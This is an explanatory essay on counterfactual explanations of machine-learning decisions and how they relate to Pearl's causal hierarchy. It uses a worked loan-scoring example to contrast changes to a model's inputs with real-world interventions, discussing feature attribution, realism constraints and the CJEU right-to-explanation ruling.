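# Counterfactual explanations and causation: what changing a model's input features shows, and what a causal counterfactual requires

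## What a counterfactual explanation says, and the causal terms needed to judge it

A counterfactual explanation is a short statement about a decision that a computer model has made about a person. It gives different values for some facts about the person, close to the real ones, at which the model would have decided differently. Credit scoring is the usual example, but researchers also use these explanations for hiring, bail and medical risk. They are useful in practice because the person learns something about their own case without anyone having to describe the inside of the model, which may have millions of parameters. The explanations are worded like everyday causal claims ("with a higher salary you would have got the loan"). Whether they are causal claims depends on exactly what they are about, and working that out requires some terms from the theory of causation.

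### A refused loan

An applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model adds the salary to five times the balance and approves the loan if the sum is at least $225,000. This applicant's sum is $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, which is $25,000 too low, so the lender refuses the loan.

A salary of $100,000 would close the gap if the balance stayed the same. So would a balance of $30,000 at the present salary, since the model counts each dollar of balance five times as much as a dollar of salary. The refusal therefore has two counterfactual explanations: a salary a third higher, or a balance a fifth higher. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) built this example in *Algorithmic Recourse* to criticise advice of this kind, because the model's formula leaves out the fact that people who earn more also tend to save more.

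Salary and balance are the model's *features*, the measured quantities X that it takes as input. The *prediction*, written Ŷ, is its output, approve or refuse. The *outcome*, written Y, is whether the applicant would actually repay the loan. The lender cares about the outcome but knows only the prediction. Much of the literature also uses "outcome" for the model's decision, which obscures the fact that a change can reverse the prediction without affecting the chance of repayment. For example, an applicant who borrows $5,000 from a relative the day before applying has the required balance but is presumably no more likely to repay.

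### The definition and its three aims

Counterfactual explanations in their present form come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which is about automated decisions under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Companies have reasons to keep their models secret, and a layperson could do little with a description of a deep neural network, so they looked for an explanation that doesn't reveal how the model works. They defined it as a statement that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values "and all other variables had remained constant".

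Many changed values will do this, and most are useless. A salary of ten million dollars would also get the loan. The definition therefore asks for the smallest change, an idea that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed "if it had been so" sentences by looking at the closest possible world in which the "if" part holds. Karimi and colleagues write the resulting search as an optimisation problem. With x for the person's own feature values, x′ for the changed ones, h for the model and d for a measure of distance:

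minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Some versions add a condition that x′ be plausible, for instance that it resemble people who actually occur in the data.

The explanation a person receives depends on the choice of d. If d is straight-line distance in dollars, the nearest approved point in the loan example has a salary about $962 higher and a balance about $4,808 higher, which would be an odd explanation to give anyone. Wachter and colleagues preferred to add up the changes feature by feature, dividing each by how much that feature typically varies across the data (its median absolute deviation). Minimising this sum tends to leave most features unchanged. In the loan example, it favours changing only the balance, provided that balances typically vary by more than a fifth as much as salaries do. If balances vary less than that, the same method favours changing the salary,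 even though the model is unchanged. Partly for this reason, Wachter and colleagues thought it often better to give a person several different explanations than a single "closest" one.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, still describe a counterfactual as the closest alternative input with a different result. They also show that the term "counterfactual explanation" can cover five distinct types, some giving *necessary* reasons and some *sufficient* ones, and that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons for a single person's case. A balance of $30,000 is sufficient in this sense because entering it in the applicant's record changes the decision. The present balance of $25,000 is not a necessary reason for the refusal, because the lender would also have refused at $20,000.

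Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result from the same model. In one experiment, they took a model that scored law students on their grades, admission-test result and race, and asked what changes to these inputs would give each of five students an average score. For two of the five, the answer included being white. Neither could act on that, but it would give them strong grounds to contest their scores.

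They remark that none of this requires "knowledge of the causal structure of the world", and they give two reasons for doing without it. First, people can use a counterfactual explanation to check their records for mistakes, and mistakes are usually independent of one another. For example, a clerk who mistypes the balance does not also change the salary. Second, accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain. For a model of diabetes risk that they tested, someone would have had to work out how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another, and then explain this to patients. They accept that a doctor choosing a treatment might want a causal model.

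They also compare the model to a person who holds beliefs. Suppose a woman trusts a stranger more because he is a Capricorn. "If he had not been a Capricorn, she would have trusted him less" is then true, and it explains her trust, although star signs have no bearing on anyone's honesty. A counterfactual about a belief can be true without reflecting any causal link in the world.

This is a good defence of the first two aims but a weaker one of the third. A person can correct a mistyped balance without changing anything else, but getting a raise usually changes other things too. Karimi and colleagues object that people learn from the explanation where they need to get to, but not how to get there. They suggest "contrastive" as a better name than "counterfactual", which they regard as a causal term.

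### Structural causal models

Suppose that people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary. The balance is then partly a product of the salary, and a full description of the situation needs a line for each:

salary := U₁

balance := 0.3 × salary + U₂

A set of equations like this is a *structural causal model*. Each equation states how a variable gets its value from its direct causes and some *background factors*, written U, which stand for everything that nobody has measured. For this applicant, 30% of the salary is $22,500, so the remaining $2,500 of the balance must come from background factors, perhaps a gift or a frugal year. The sign := means that the variables on the right determine the one on the left. Algebra would let us solve the second line for the salary, but the causal claim runs only from salary to balance, so an inheritance that increased the balance would not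 raise the salary.

The formal definition in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) has four parts: the background factors, the variables under study, one function for each of those variables, and a probability distribution over the background factors. The distribution describes the population. In a simulated version of the loan case, Karimi and colleagues drew salaries that averaged $100,000 and let U₂ vary around zero with a standard deviation of $2,500.

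A *causal graph* keeps the structure and drops the numbers. It has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, here from salary to balance, and from both of them to the prediction. These arrows do not all have the same standing. Anyone with access to the lender's model can check the two that point to the prediction, exactly and as often as they like. The arrow from salary to balance is a claim about how people live, and the formula "salary + 5 × balance" contains no trace of it. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) draws the contrast in these terms: work on counterfactual explanations commonly treats the features as inputs that one can adjust independently, while a causal account treats them as variables that affect one another. (If the graph also included repayment, the arrows into it would be a further claim about the world, and a harder one to check.)

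### Interventions and confounding

To *intervene* on a variable is to set its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the equations, this means replacing the variable's own equation with a constant. In the graph, it means removing the arrows that point into the variable. An intervention that sets X to the value x is written do(X = x).

The intervention do(balance = $30,000) could represent a gift from a relative that brings the account to exactly that sum. It replaces the line "balance := 0.3 × salary + U₂" with "balance := 30,000" and leaves the salary at $75,000, because changing an effect does not change its cause. The intervention do(salary = $100,000), a raise, replaces the salary's line but keeps the balance's line, so the balance rises too. The clause about all other variables remaining constant is therefore accurate for the gift but not for the raise,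 at least if the raise lasts long enough for savings to build up.

The equations so far assume that U₁ and U₂ are independent, but often they are not. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and they are also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Comparing people who enrolled with people who did not therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effect of motivation. This mixing is called *confounding*, and motivation is the confounder.

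In the loan case, family wealth could play the same part. Rich parents may help a child into a well-paid job and also put money into the child's account. If the lender has recorded family wealth, an analyst can compare people whose families are equally rich. If nobody has recorded it, its influence is included in both U₁ and U₂. The assumption of *no hidden confounding* rules this out by requiring that no unmeasured factor affects two of the modelled variables. Some authors make this assumption part of the definition of a structural causal model, but Bareinboim and colleagues do not. Their practice seems better, since the assumption is substantial and easier to question when stated separately.

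### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. Association concerns what we can expect when we *see* something, intervention concerns what would happen if we *did* something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently. The question about salaries and savings is different at each level.

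| Level | In symbols | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(balance given salary = $100,000) | What do applicants who earn $100,000 have in the bank? |
| Intervention | P(balance given do(salary = $100,000)) | What would applicants have in the bank if something raised or lowered every salary to $100,000? |
| Counterfactual | P(balance, had salary been $100,000, given salary = $75,000 and balance = $25,000) | What would this applicant, who earns $75,000 and has $25,000, have had in the bank on a salary of $100,000? |

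In the simulated population, where nothing confounds salary and balance, seeing and doing give the same average answer, $30,000. The counterfactual answer is $32,500, because this applicant keeps the extra $2,500 that the background factors supplied. If family wealth confounded salary and balance, seeing and doing would also give different answers. People who already earn $100,000 might have $35,000 on average, with $5,000 of it from their parents, and a raise would not give anyone else that $5,000.

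A drug can appear to help in patient records even though giving it to everyone would lower survival. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps these patients and harms the others. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients in this population show. The drug therefore looks very effective in the records, where 74% of those who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But only 25% would survive if everyone had to take it, compared with 40% if no one could take it. A separate, counterfactual question is how many of the patients who died without taking the drug would have lived had they taken it. In this example, only about 2% would have.

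Intervention and counterfactual are easier to confuse than seeing and doing, because both involve a change that has not happened. Wang and colleagues borrow an example that separates them. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads pays as much on average as calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. The counterfactual also uses what is known about this particular flip. Since you called heads and lost, the coin must have landed tails, and calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer.

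*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically about the future and counterfactual questions as about past events. Both matter to a refused applicant, because the refusal is past and the next application is still to come. Karimi and colleagues point out that one calculation can serve for both "what would have been" and "what will be", as long as the laws that govern the situation stay the same in between. That condition can fail, because lenders revise their models.

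The levels are also ordered. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains that if a model is enough to answer counterfactual questions, it is also enough to answer the other two kinds. The reverse does not hold. For example, a shop cannot tell from its sales records alone what customers would do if the price doubled. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one.

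A counterfactual explanation is hard to assign to one level of this scheme. Credit models are usually fitted to past records, and *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) holds that standard machine learning models can generally handle only observational questions, those of association. Yet replacing the balance in the applicant's record while holding the salary fixed looks very much like an intervention. The resulting sentence, "had your balance been $30,000, you would have got the loan", is phrased like a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, since it concerns one person and runs contrary to fact. But the lender only computed salary + 5 × balance twice, once with the real numbers and once with the changed ones. It is therefore also unclear whether the explanation is a claim about the lender's model or about the applicant's life.

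## What changing a model's inputs shows about the model

A counterfactual explanation does make a causal claim, but only about the model's prediction. The argument for this has four premises, stated here for the refused loan:

1. The lender's model computes the prediction from its inputs and nothing else, so identical records always get identical predictions.
2. The inputs are entries in a record. Anyone who can run the model can set each entry to any value, whatever the other entries are.
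3. The clause "all other variables had remained constant" fixes the remaining entries too, at the values they already have.
4. Running the model on the changed record shows which prediction results.

"Had your balance been $30,000, you would have got the loan" then means that the model approves the record produced by do(salary entry = $75,000, balance entry = $30,000). This is a joint intervention because it sets every input at once, including the salary entry, which keeps its old value. Wachter and colleagues similarly consider their method closer to Pearl's "mini-surgeries" on equations than to the "miracles" by which Lewis imagined a different world coming about.

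This reading also explains why the claim was hard to place on Pearl's ladder. The equation for the prediction, Ŷ := h(X), has no background factors, so the input values fully determine the prediction. Seeing a record with the values x′, setting a record to x′ and asking what this applicant's record would have produced at x′ therefore all give the same answer, h(x′). The three levels can give different answers only when something outside the stated values can still affect the outcome.

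The premises can fail, for example if the lender retrains the model between two applications or lets a loan officer overrule it. The claim is then still true of the original model, but we can no longer infer from it what the lender will do. Premise 2 also needs care when the software calculates one input from others. If it calculates a debt-to-income ratio from the application form, changing the income but not the ratio creates a record that the software would never produce. The sensible remedy is to change the entries on the form and treat the ratio calculation as part of the model.

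None of the four premises is about how the applicant came to have $25,000, how anyone might come to have $30,000, or whether either person would repay.

### Inputs and the facts they record

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a true feature of a person or object, such as the money actually in an account, from the corresponding input, the number someone enters into the algorithm. The two usually share a name and a value, but they are separate variables in the causal graph. An arrow runs from each true feature to its input, and arrows run from the inputs to the prediction. Intervening on an input removes the arrow from its true feature and leaves the true features unchanged.

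An analyst who distinguishes a model's inputs from the real-world features they represent can remain neutral about how salary, savings and everything else affect one another in people's lives. The only causal knowledge the analyst needs is that the inputs cause the output. Janzing and colleagues add that the output is a product of the system and "not a property of the external world".

Suppose a clerk types $25,000 for an applicant who really has $30,000. Correcting the record changes the model's input but nothing about the applicant, and the counterfactual explanation predicts the result exactly. A raise, by contrast, would change the applicant's actual finances. Wachter and colleagues pass over this distinction when they write that counterfactuals describe how a decision depended on "external facts". Strictly, the decision depended on the record of those facts, which is why the mistyped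 figure led to a refusal even though the true figure was in the applicant's favour.

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, doubts that even the step from input to output is causal. On this view, a trained model is a mathematical function, which does not cause anything, and software in general is an abstract specification that many computers can carry out. The output depends on the input as a sum depends on the numbers added. That kind of dependence can run in both directions, as when tools that search for counterfactual explanations start from the desired output and work back to an input. Buijsman explains the direction from input to output by the order of execution, because any computer running the software has to read the input before it can produce the output.

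This seems right about the function h. But the applicant is complaining about a physical event that had causes, when a computer read a record and returned a refusal. Buijsman accepts this, and notes that the easiest way to evaluate the counterfactual is to run an implementation on the changed input, provided that the code has no bugs and the hardware works. If the lender's code does have a bug, the applicant needs to know how the installed system responds, even if that differs from its specification. Premise 1 is therefore best read as being about the system in use. The check in premise 4 is the same whether premise 1 is about the function or the system.

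### True to the model or true to the data

*Feature attribution*, a related method of explanation, has produced a long dispute over the same boundary. It divides a prediction among the features, attributing part of the low score to the salary, for example, and part to the balance. The most popular version uses Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings. The calculation adds features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected prediction when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

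The difficulty is what to assume about the features that have not yet joined. In the simulated population described earlier, applicants average $100,000 in salary and $30,000 in savings, so the lender's sum averages $250,000. Now let the refused applicant's salary of $75,000 join first:

- The *interventional* method sets the salary input to $75,000 and draws the balance from the whole population. The expected sum is $75,000 + 5 × $30,000 = $225,000, a fall of $25,000.
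- The *observational* method asks what balance to expect of people who earn $75,000, which is $22,500. The expected sum is $187,500, a fall of $62,500.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional method with a small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value is equally common. For someone with two 1s, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the inputs share the difference of ½. The observational method takes into account that the second input reveals the first. The second input therefore contributes ½ when it is added first and nothing when it is added second. It receives the average of these, ¼, although the model never uses it. The interventional method gives it zero.

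The creators of SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular, defined the observational version but found it hard to compute, so they used the interventional version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version was the right quantity all along, and that researchers who tried to improve the package by estimating the observational version more accurately were making it worse.

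In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied that the choice of method depends on the purpose, and they tested each method on a task that suited it. For the first task, they trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They used each method to rank every applicant's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten features, in that order, with their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the other ranking did.

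This is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the score moves when someone replaces the feature with the average, so the ranking was almost certain to do better on this test. The simulations that Janzing and colleagues ran on linear models have a similar weakness, because they used this same product as the correct answer. Chen and colleagues also describe their result as helping applicants to change their features, but their experiment changed entries in records and did not require any applicant to make a real change, such as paying off a debt.

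The second task was to find genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, a kind of regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit to genes that the model had dropped. This is useful for choosing which genes to test next, but the observational values are still not causal, since a gene can get credit merely because it is correlated with one that affects the response.

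The interventional side of this dispute is the relevant one for judging a counterfactual explanation, because the explanation is about what the model returns for a changed record. The word *interventional* can mislead, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes interventional values as suited to causal reasoning under the implicit assumption that one can intervene on the features independently. That assumption is trivially true of a model's inputs but usually false of people's actual salaries and savings. The same review asks researchers to name the version they compute, and cites a catalogue of four versions. Some work now computes values from both sides of the dispute. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares them in a fairness audit of a model that predicts income.

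The main complaint against the interventional method also applies to counterfactual explanations. Mixing one person's salary with another's balance can create records that no real person would have, and the model's behaviour on them may be arbitrary. Wachter and colleagues found an extreme case in their model of law students' grades, where race was coded 0 or 1. Until they restricted the search to those two codes, it returned counterfactuals with a race of 0.49 or 2.02. In the second case, the search had also changed the exam score to 39.2 and the earlier grade average to 2.6. Anyone can run the model and confirm that it predicts an average grade for that combination, but the result is useless. Rules that keep counterfactuals plausible therefore make them more relevant but not more causal.

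### How much one counterfactual reveals

A single counterfactual may leave out most of what matters, even as an explanation of the model alone. Two philosophical papers argue this, both starting from James Woodward's account of causation, which is close to Pearl's. For Woodward, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables stay fixed.

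Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, applies this definition to the model itself and sets aside causation among the real features. Baron argues that to understand why a model refused a loan, a person must hold a true belief about what caused the refusal. On Baron's account, counterfactual explanations guarantee that whatever they report is a genuine cause, but not that they report every cause.

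Counterfactual explanations meet the first condition because each describes a change to some inputs that reverses the prediction while the others stay fixed, which is Woodward's test. If an explanation changes twenty inputs together, Baron treats the twenty as one variable and calls each of them part of a cause. Counterfactual explanations fail the second condition because they report only the smallest change that reverses the prediction. In the loan example, an applicant who is told only the new balance does not learn that a higher salary would also have worked. Baron imagines a dishonest bank that measures distance so that a change of race always counts as further away than any other change. Race could then decide applications and never appear in an explanation. Well-meaning designers can also hide the role of race, since many methods leave out features that a person cannot change.

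The guarantee that these explanations identify genuine causes is a little weaker than Baron claims. Suppose an explanation raises the balance to $30,000 and also changes the applicant's postcode, which the model ignores. Changing both reverses the prediction, so the postcode is part of a cause on Baron's definition. The smallest-change rule normally prevents this, because a search that penalizes every altered feature would have left the postcode unchanged. Methods that relax the rule to offer more varied or more realistic examples lose that protection. They can recover it by restoring each changed feature to its original value in turn and running the model again.

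Baron is also too cautious about inputs that depend on one another, and suggests grouping them so that nobody has to change one alone. Grouping is needed only where the software calculates one input from another. Salary and savings depend on each other in people's lives, but their entries in a record can still be changed separately, so they don't need to be grouped.

Baron's remedy is to give people one list of everything that caused the prediction, perhaps as a searchable database, and another of changes they could realistically make. The lists would often differ. In one of Baron's examples, being six years younger would have reversed a loan refusal, which is informative about the model but doesn't help the applicant. Baron admits that it is an open question whether anyone can compute the full list for a large model, since the number of combinations to check grows very quickly.

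White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) are more critical in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*. They accept that the values of the inputs cause the prediction, but for Woodward an explanation also needs a generalisation, an at least approximately true equation that shows how the effect varies with its causes. They remark that no physicist would offer a few counterfactual instances in place of the governing equation. In their example, Mr Jones earns $32,000 and learns that he would have got a loan if he earned $35,000. That counterfactual is consistent with a model that ignores his income until it reaches exactly $35,000, and also with one that would approve him at $34,000 if he enrolled on an MBA.

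The disagreement with Baron is therefore mostly about what counts as an explanation, and hardly at all about what counts as a cause. A single counterfactual gives the applicant only one combination of salary and balance that meets the lender's rule. If the applicant knows the equation, "salary + 5 × balance must reach $225,000", they can work out every counterfactual, including mixed ones such as $10,000 more in salary with $3,000 more in the bank.

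But most models have no such simple rule, so an equation can only approximate them. White and d'Avila Garcez use their own method, CLEAR, which fits a regression to the model's behaviour around one person. For someone to whom a neural network gave a 26% chance of earning over $50,000, the equation estimated that changing marital status to "married" would raise the figure to 61%. Running the network with that change gave 57%. The equation covers other changes too, but its estimate was slightly off, whereas the single counterfactual was exact. White and d'Avila Garcez also concede that a bank's customer may want only the features that mattered most.

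The equation in the marriage example is causal only with respect to the network's output, and does not show that getting married raises a person's pay. White and d'Avila Garcez keep these two claims separate. They also contrast their complaint with that of Karimi and colleagues, who object that counterfactual explanations ignore the causes of the inputs. Even a perfect equation for the lender's model would not answer that objection.

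### Auditing and contesting a decision

Some uses of counterfactual explanations need no causal model of the world. Suppose a clinic's software gives a traveller a high Covid risk score. The score becomes low when someone changes her country of origin in the record but not her symptoms, vaccinations or recent contacts. She now knows that her origin made the difference and can contest the score on that basis. Nobody has to work out how likely she would be to have Covid if she had come from another country, which is a very hard question and perhaps an unclear one.

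The test shows that the model used the traveller's origin, but not whether it was wrong to do so. On that question, the clinic might cite infection rates and the traveller might cite discrimination law.

A negative result proves much less, because changing the country together with another entry might alter the score even if changing the country alone does not. The model may also rely on a stand-in for country, such as first language or postcode. Observational attributions can help find stand-ins because they give credit to features that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with the features the model uses. An auditor could look for similar traces of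 an excluded sensitive feature, though Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins. Wachter and colleagues expected large-scale statistical analysis to work better than explanations of single decisions for studying bias across a whole population.

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly because they held that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people subject to automated decisions do have "a genuine right to an explanation". This gives people who contest such decisions more support than the law previously seemed to offer. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told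 her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. This counts against giving customers only the kind of equation that White and d'Avila Garcez want.

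The judgment has one sentence on counterfactuals. Under it, the Austrian court hearing the case "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently clear to tell the customer how far her result would have changed if the company had used different data about her. The sentence allows such an explanation but does not require one, and the Austrian court decides whether it is enough. The sentence concerns the data used in the assessment, and does not require the company to say how the customer could come to have different data or whether she would then be more likely to pay.

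A single nearest counterfactual might still not satisfy the ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union also requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. If the explanation mentions only a different address, the customer cannot tell whether her age or sex also counted.

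## Observing a different feature value and setting one

The explanation "With a balance of $30,000 you would have got the loan" leaves out any change in the applicant's salary, because the lender's test held the salary entry fixed. But people with more money in the bank usually earn more too. Anyone who wants to apply the explanation beyond the lender's model therefore needs to know what else would be different if the balance were higher, and this question can be read in two ways.

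They correspond to the first two levels of Pearl's ladder. The *observational* reading is about the salaries of applicants who already have $30,000, and the *interventional* reading is about what the salary would be if something raised the balance to $30,000. With X₁ for the salary, X₂ for the balance and a vertical bar for "given", the two answers are:

P(X₁ | X₂ = x) and P(X₁ | do(X₂ = x))

An analyst can estimate the first from the lender's records. The second also depends on what causes what.

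### A deposit and a raise

In the simulated population of Karimi and colleagues, salaries have a standard deviation of about $31,600, and the noise in the savings equation has one of $2,500. To predict salary from balance with a straight line, we divide the covariance of the two by the variance of the balance. In thousands of dollars, this gives a slope of:

0.3 × 31.6² / (0.3² × 31.6² + 2.5²) ≈ 300 / 96.25 ≈ 3.12

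A balance that is $5,000 higher therefore goes with a salary that is about $15,600 higher on average. People with $25,000 in the bank earn about $84,400, and people with $30,000 earn about $100,000. (Simply dividing $5,000 by 0.3 would give $16,700. The true figure is a little lower because some people owe their high balance to luck and not to their pay.)

By contrast, a $5,000 deposit from a relative does not change the salary. In symbols, P(X₁ | do(X₂ = x)) = P(X₁) for every x. The average salary would be $100,000 whether deposits and withdrawals brought every account to $25,000 or to $30,000.

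In the other direction, from salary to balance, observing a different value and setting one give the same result, because nothing confounds salary and balance here. People who earn $10,000 more have $3,000 more in the bank on average, and a $10,000 raise also increases savings by $3,000. An analyst who checked only this direction might wrongly conclude that the records are enough to predict the effects of any change.

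### The same records from different causes

Hidden confounding removes this agreement. Consider a second population in which family wealth, W, determines people's salaries and also supplies their savings:

salary := W

balance := 0.3 × W + U₂

Let W be distributed exactly as salaries were before. Nobody's salary really depends on family wealth alone, but assuming it does makes every combination of salary and balance exactly as common as in the first population. People who earn $10,000 more still have $3,000 more in the bank. But salary no longer affects balance, so a raise adds nothing to anyone's savings. If salary and family wealth both affect balance, as in "balance := 0.2 × salary + 0.1 × W + U₂", the records are again the same, but a $10,000 raise adds $2,000.

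Balance could even influence salary, for instance if savings let people hold out for a better-paid job. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, points out that any joint distribution of two variables can be produced by a model in which the first causes the second and by another in which the second causes the first. More data of the same kind does not help to choose between them.

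| What causes what | Average effect of a $10,000 raise on the balance | Average effect of a $5,000 deposit on the salary |
|---|---|---|
| Salary affects balance | +$3,000 | none |
| Balance affects salary | none | +$15,600 |
| Family wealth affects both | none | none |
| *Difference in the records, in all three cases* | +$3,000 | +$15,600 |

An experiment could distinguish the three cases. If someone gave raises to randomly chosen people and their balances went up, that would show that salary affects balance. Depositing money into randomly chosen people's accounts would test whether balance affects salary. Without experiments, an analyst has to use outside knowledge, such as the fact that employers don't look at bank statements when they set pay.

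### What realistic counterfactuals establish

Most attempts to make counterfactual explanations more useful have focused on making them more realistic. The basic idea is a density constraint, which limits the search to points x where the data density p(x) exceeds some threshold. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses an approximation of the density that guarantees a minimum density for the counterfactual it returns.

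Requiring counterfactuals to lie where data are dense can make them more robust and prevents some strange suggestions. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, note that classifiers vary most where data are sparse, so an explanation from such a region may fail when the lender switches models. In the loan population, a balance of $30,000 is three standard deviations above what is expected for a salary of $75,000. A strict density rule would reject that combination in favour of one such as a salary of $90,000 with a balance of $27,000, which is very ordinary and also reaches the lender's threshold.

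But suppose the applicant takes this as advice and gets a raise of $15,000. If salary affects balance, the raise adds $4,500 to the balance, and the lender's sum rises to $237,500, more than enough. If family wealth explains both, the balance stays at $25,000, the sum is only $215,000, and the lender refuses again. A density method would suggest the same point in both populations, because their records are identical. So would any other method that uses only the records and the lender's model.

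Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, require a counterfactual to be realistic and to be reachable through realistic intermediate steps. They object that a lender might tell a low-skilled applicant to double their salary, which is hard to do without first gaining skills. Their method treats the people in the training data as points and links those with similar features. Each link has a weight, which is higher the further apart the two people are and lower where the data are dense. A standard shortest-path search then finds the chain of links with the lowest total weight from the applicant to someone for whom the model predicts approval with enough confidence. The chosen counterfactual can therefore be further from the applicant than another one that lies across a gap in the data.

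*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes the claim that such a path makes the counterfactual actionable as a hypothesis of this method. The weak point is that each link joins two different people, and perhaps nobody has ever moved from one position to the other. Each link also has the same weight in both directions, so a dense path from age 40 to age 43 is equally dense in reverse. Poyiadzi and colleagues admit in a footnote that rules about age and sex have to come from domain knowledge, which they call essential. Their algorithm can accept such rules but cannot derive them from the density.

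Tests of FACE show how much its results depend on those rules. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, counted how often counterfactuals from various methods obeyed the rule that a person's age must not fall. On Folktables, a dataset of US incomes, FACE produced no outliers by their density measure, yet only 4% of its counterfactuals obeyed the rule. On two other income datasets, 32% and 73% did.

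Generative models are now a common way to produce realistic counterfactuals. REVISE, the method in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019), trains a network that compresses each record into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the record from them. It then adjusts these numbers until the rebuilt record gets the favourable decision. More recent work uses normalising flows, generative models that also give exact likelihoods. *FlowCF* (2026) describes this work as focused on plausibility and diversity.

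Such models do not guarantee even realism. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, REVISE suggested a most recent bill of about $2,060 and a highest bill over the last six months of about $1,549, a contradiction they point out themselves. In the comparison by Markou and colleagues, REVISE produced no outliers on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, but only 7% of its counterfactuals obeyed the age rule.

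Joshi and colleagues also suggest that modelling the data distribution can reduce a problem with earlier advice, which ignored how changing one feature affects others. Their suggestion is right for a raise in the first population, where observing a value and setting it give the same result, but wrong for a deposit.

The mistake is easiest to see in a method that makes the dependence between features explicit. In *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*, Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci (2022) let the user choose a feature to change directly, and a generative model then changes the correlated features as an "indirect" effect. If the user chose the balance, a linear model of this kind would add $3.12 of salary for every extra dollar in the bank. The method would recommend a deposit of about $3,080, with $9,600 of extra salary making up the rest. If the applicant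 actually deposited that amount, the lender's sum would be $215,400 and the lender would refuse the application again. The extra salary isn't an effect of the deposit, though it can be a sensible answer to a backtracking question about what would probably have led to the higher balance.

Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their results "should not be mistaken for causal recourses". Their opening example shows why one correlation cannot describe the effect of every action. A person can raise their income by getting a promotion, which lets their time in the job keep growing, or by moving to another company, which resets it to zero. The correlation between income and time in the job is an average over people who did either.

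Realistic methods, when they work, can show that a combination of features occurs. This is useful, but Karimi and colleagues distinguish it from whether anyone can bring the combination about. Many people may resemble the applicant in everything except a higher credit score, but nobody can set their own credit score directly. It changes only when something else does, such as their salary or savings.

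### Adding causal constraints

In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) argue that feasibility is "fundamentally a causal concept" and that statistical constraints alone cannot ensure it. One of their examples is advising an applicant to get a Master's degree without getting older. The resulting record is realistic, since plenty of people the applicant's age have the degree, but this applicant would need time to study for it.

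They therefore change how the search measures distance. For a feature with no causes in the model, they compare the new value with the person's old value, as usual. For a feature with known causes, they compare the new value with the one that the *new values of its causes* predict. In the loan case, with f for the savings equation, the distance becomes:

distance(new salary, old salary) + distance(new balance, f(new salary))

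A salary of $90,000 now moves the balance towards $27,000, and the old balance of $25,000 no longer matters. A higher balance does not raise the salary in the same way, because the first term keeps the salary close to its old value. This direction of influence comes from the causal graph that the analyst supplied. If the analyst drew the arrow the wrong way round, the method would keep the balance close to its old value and adjust the salary to match the balance.

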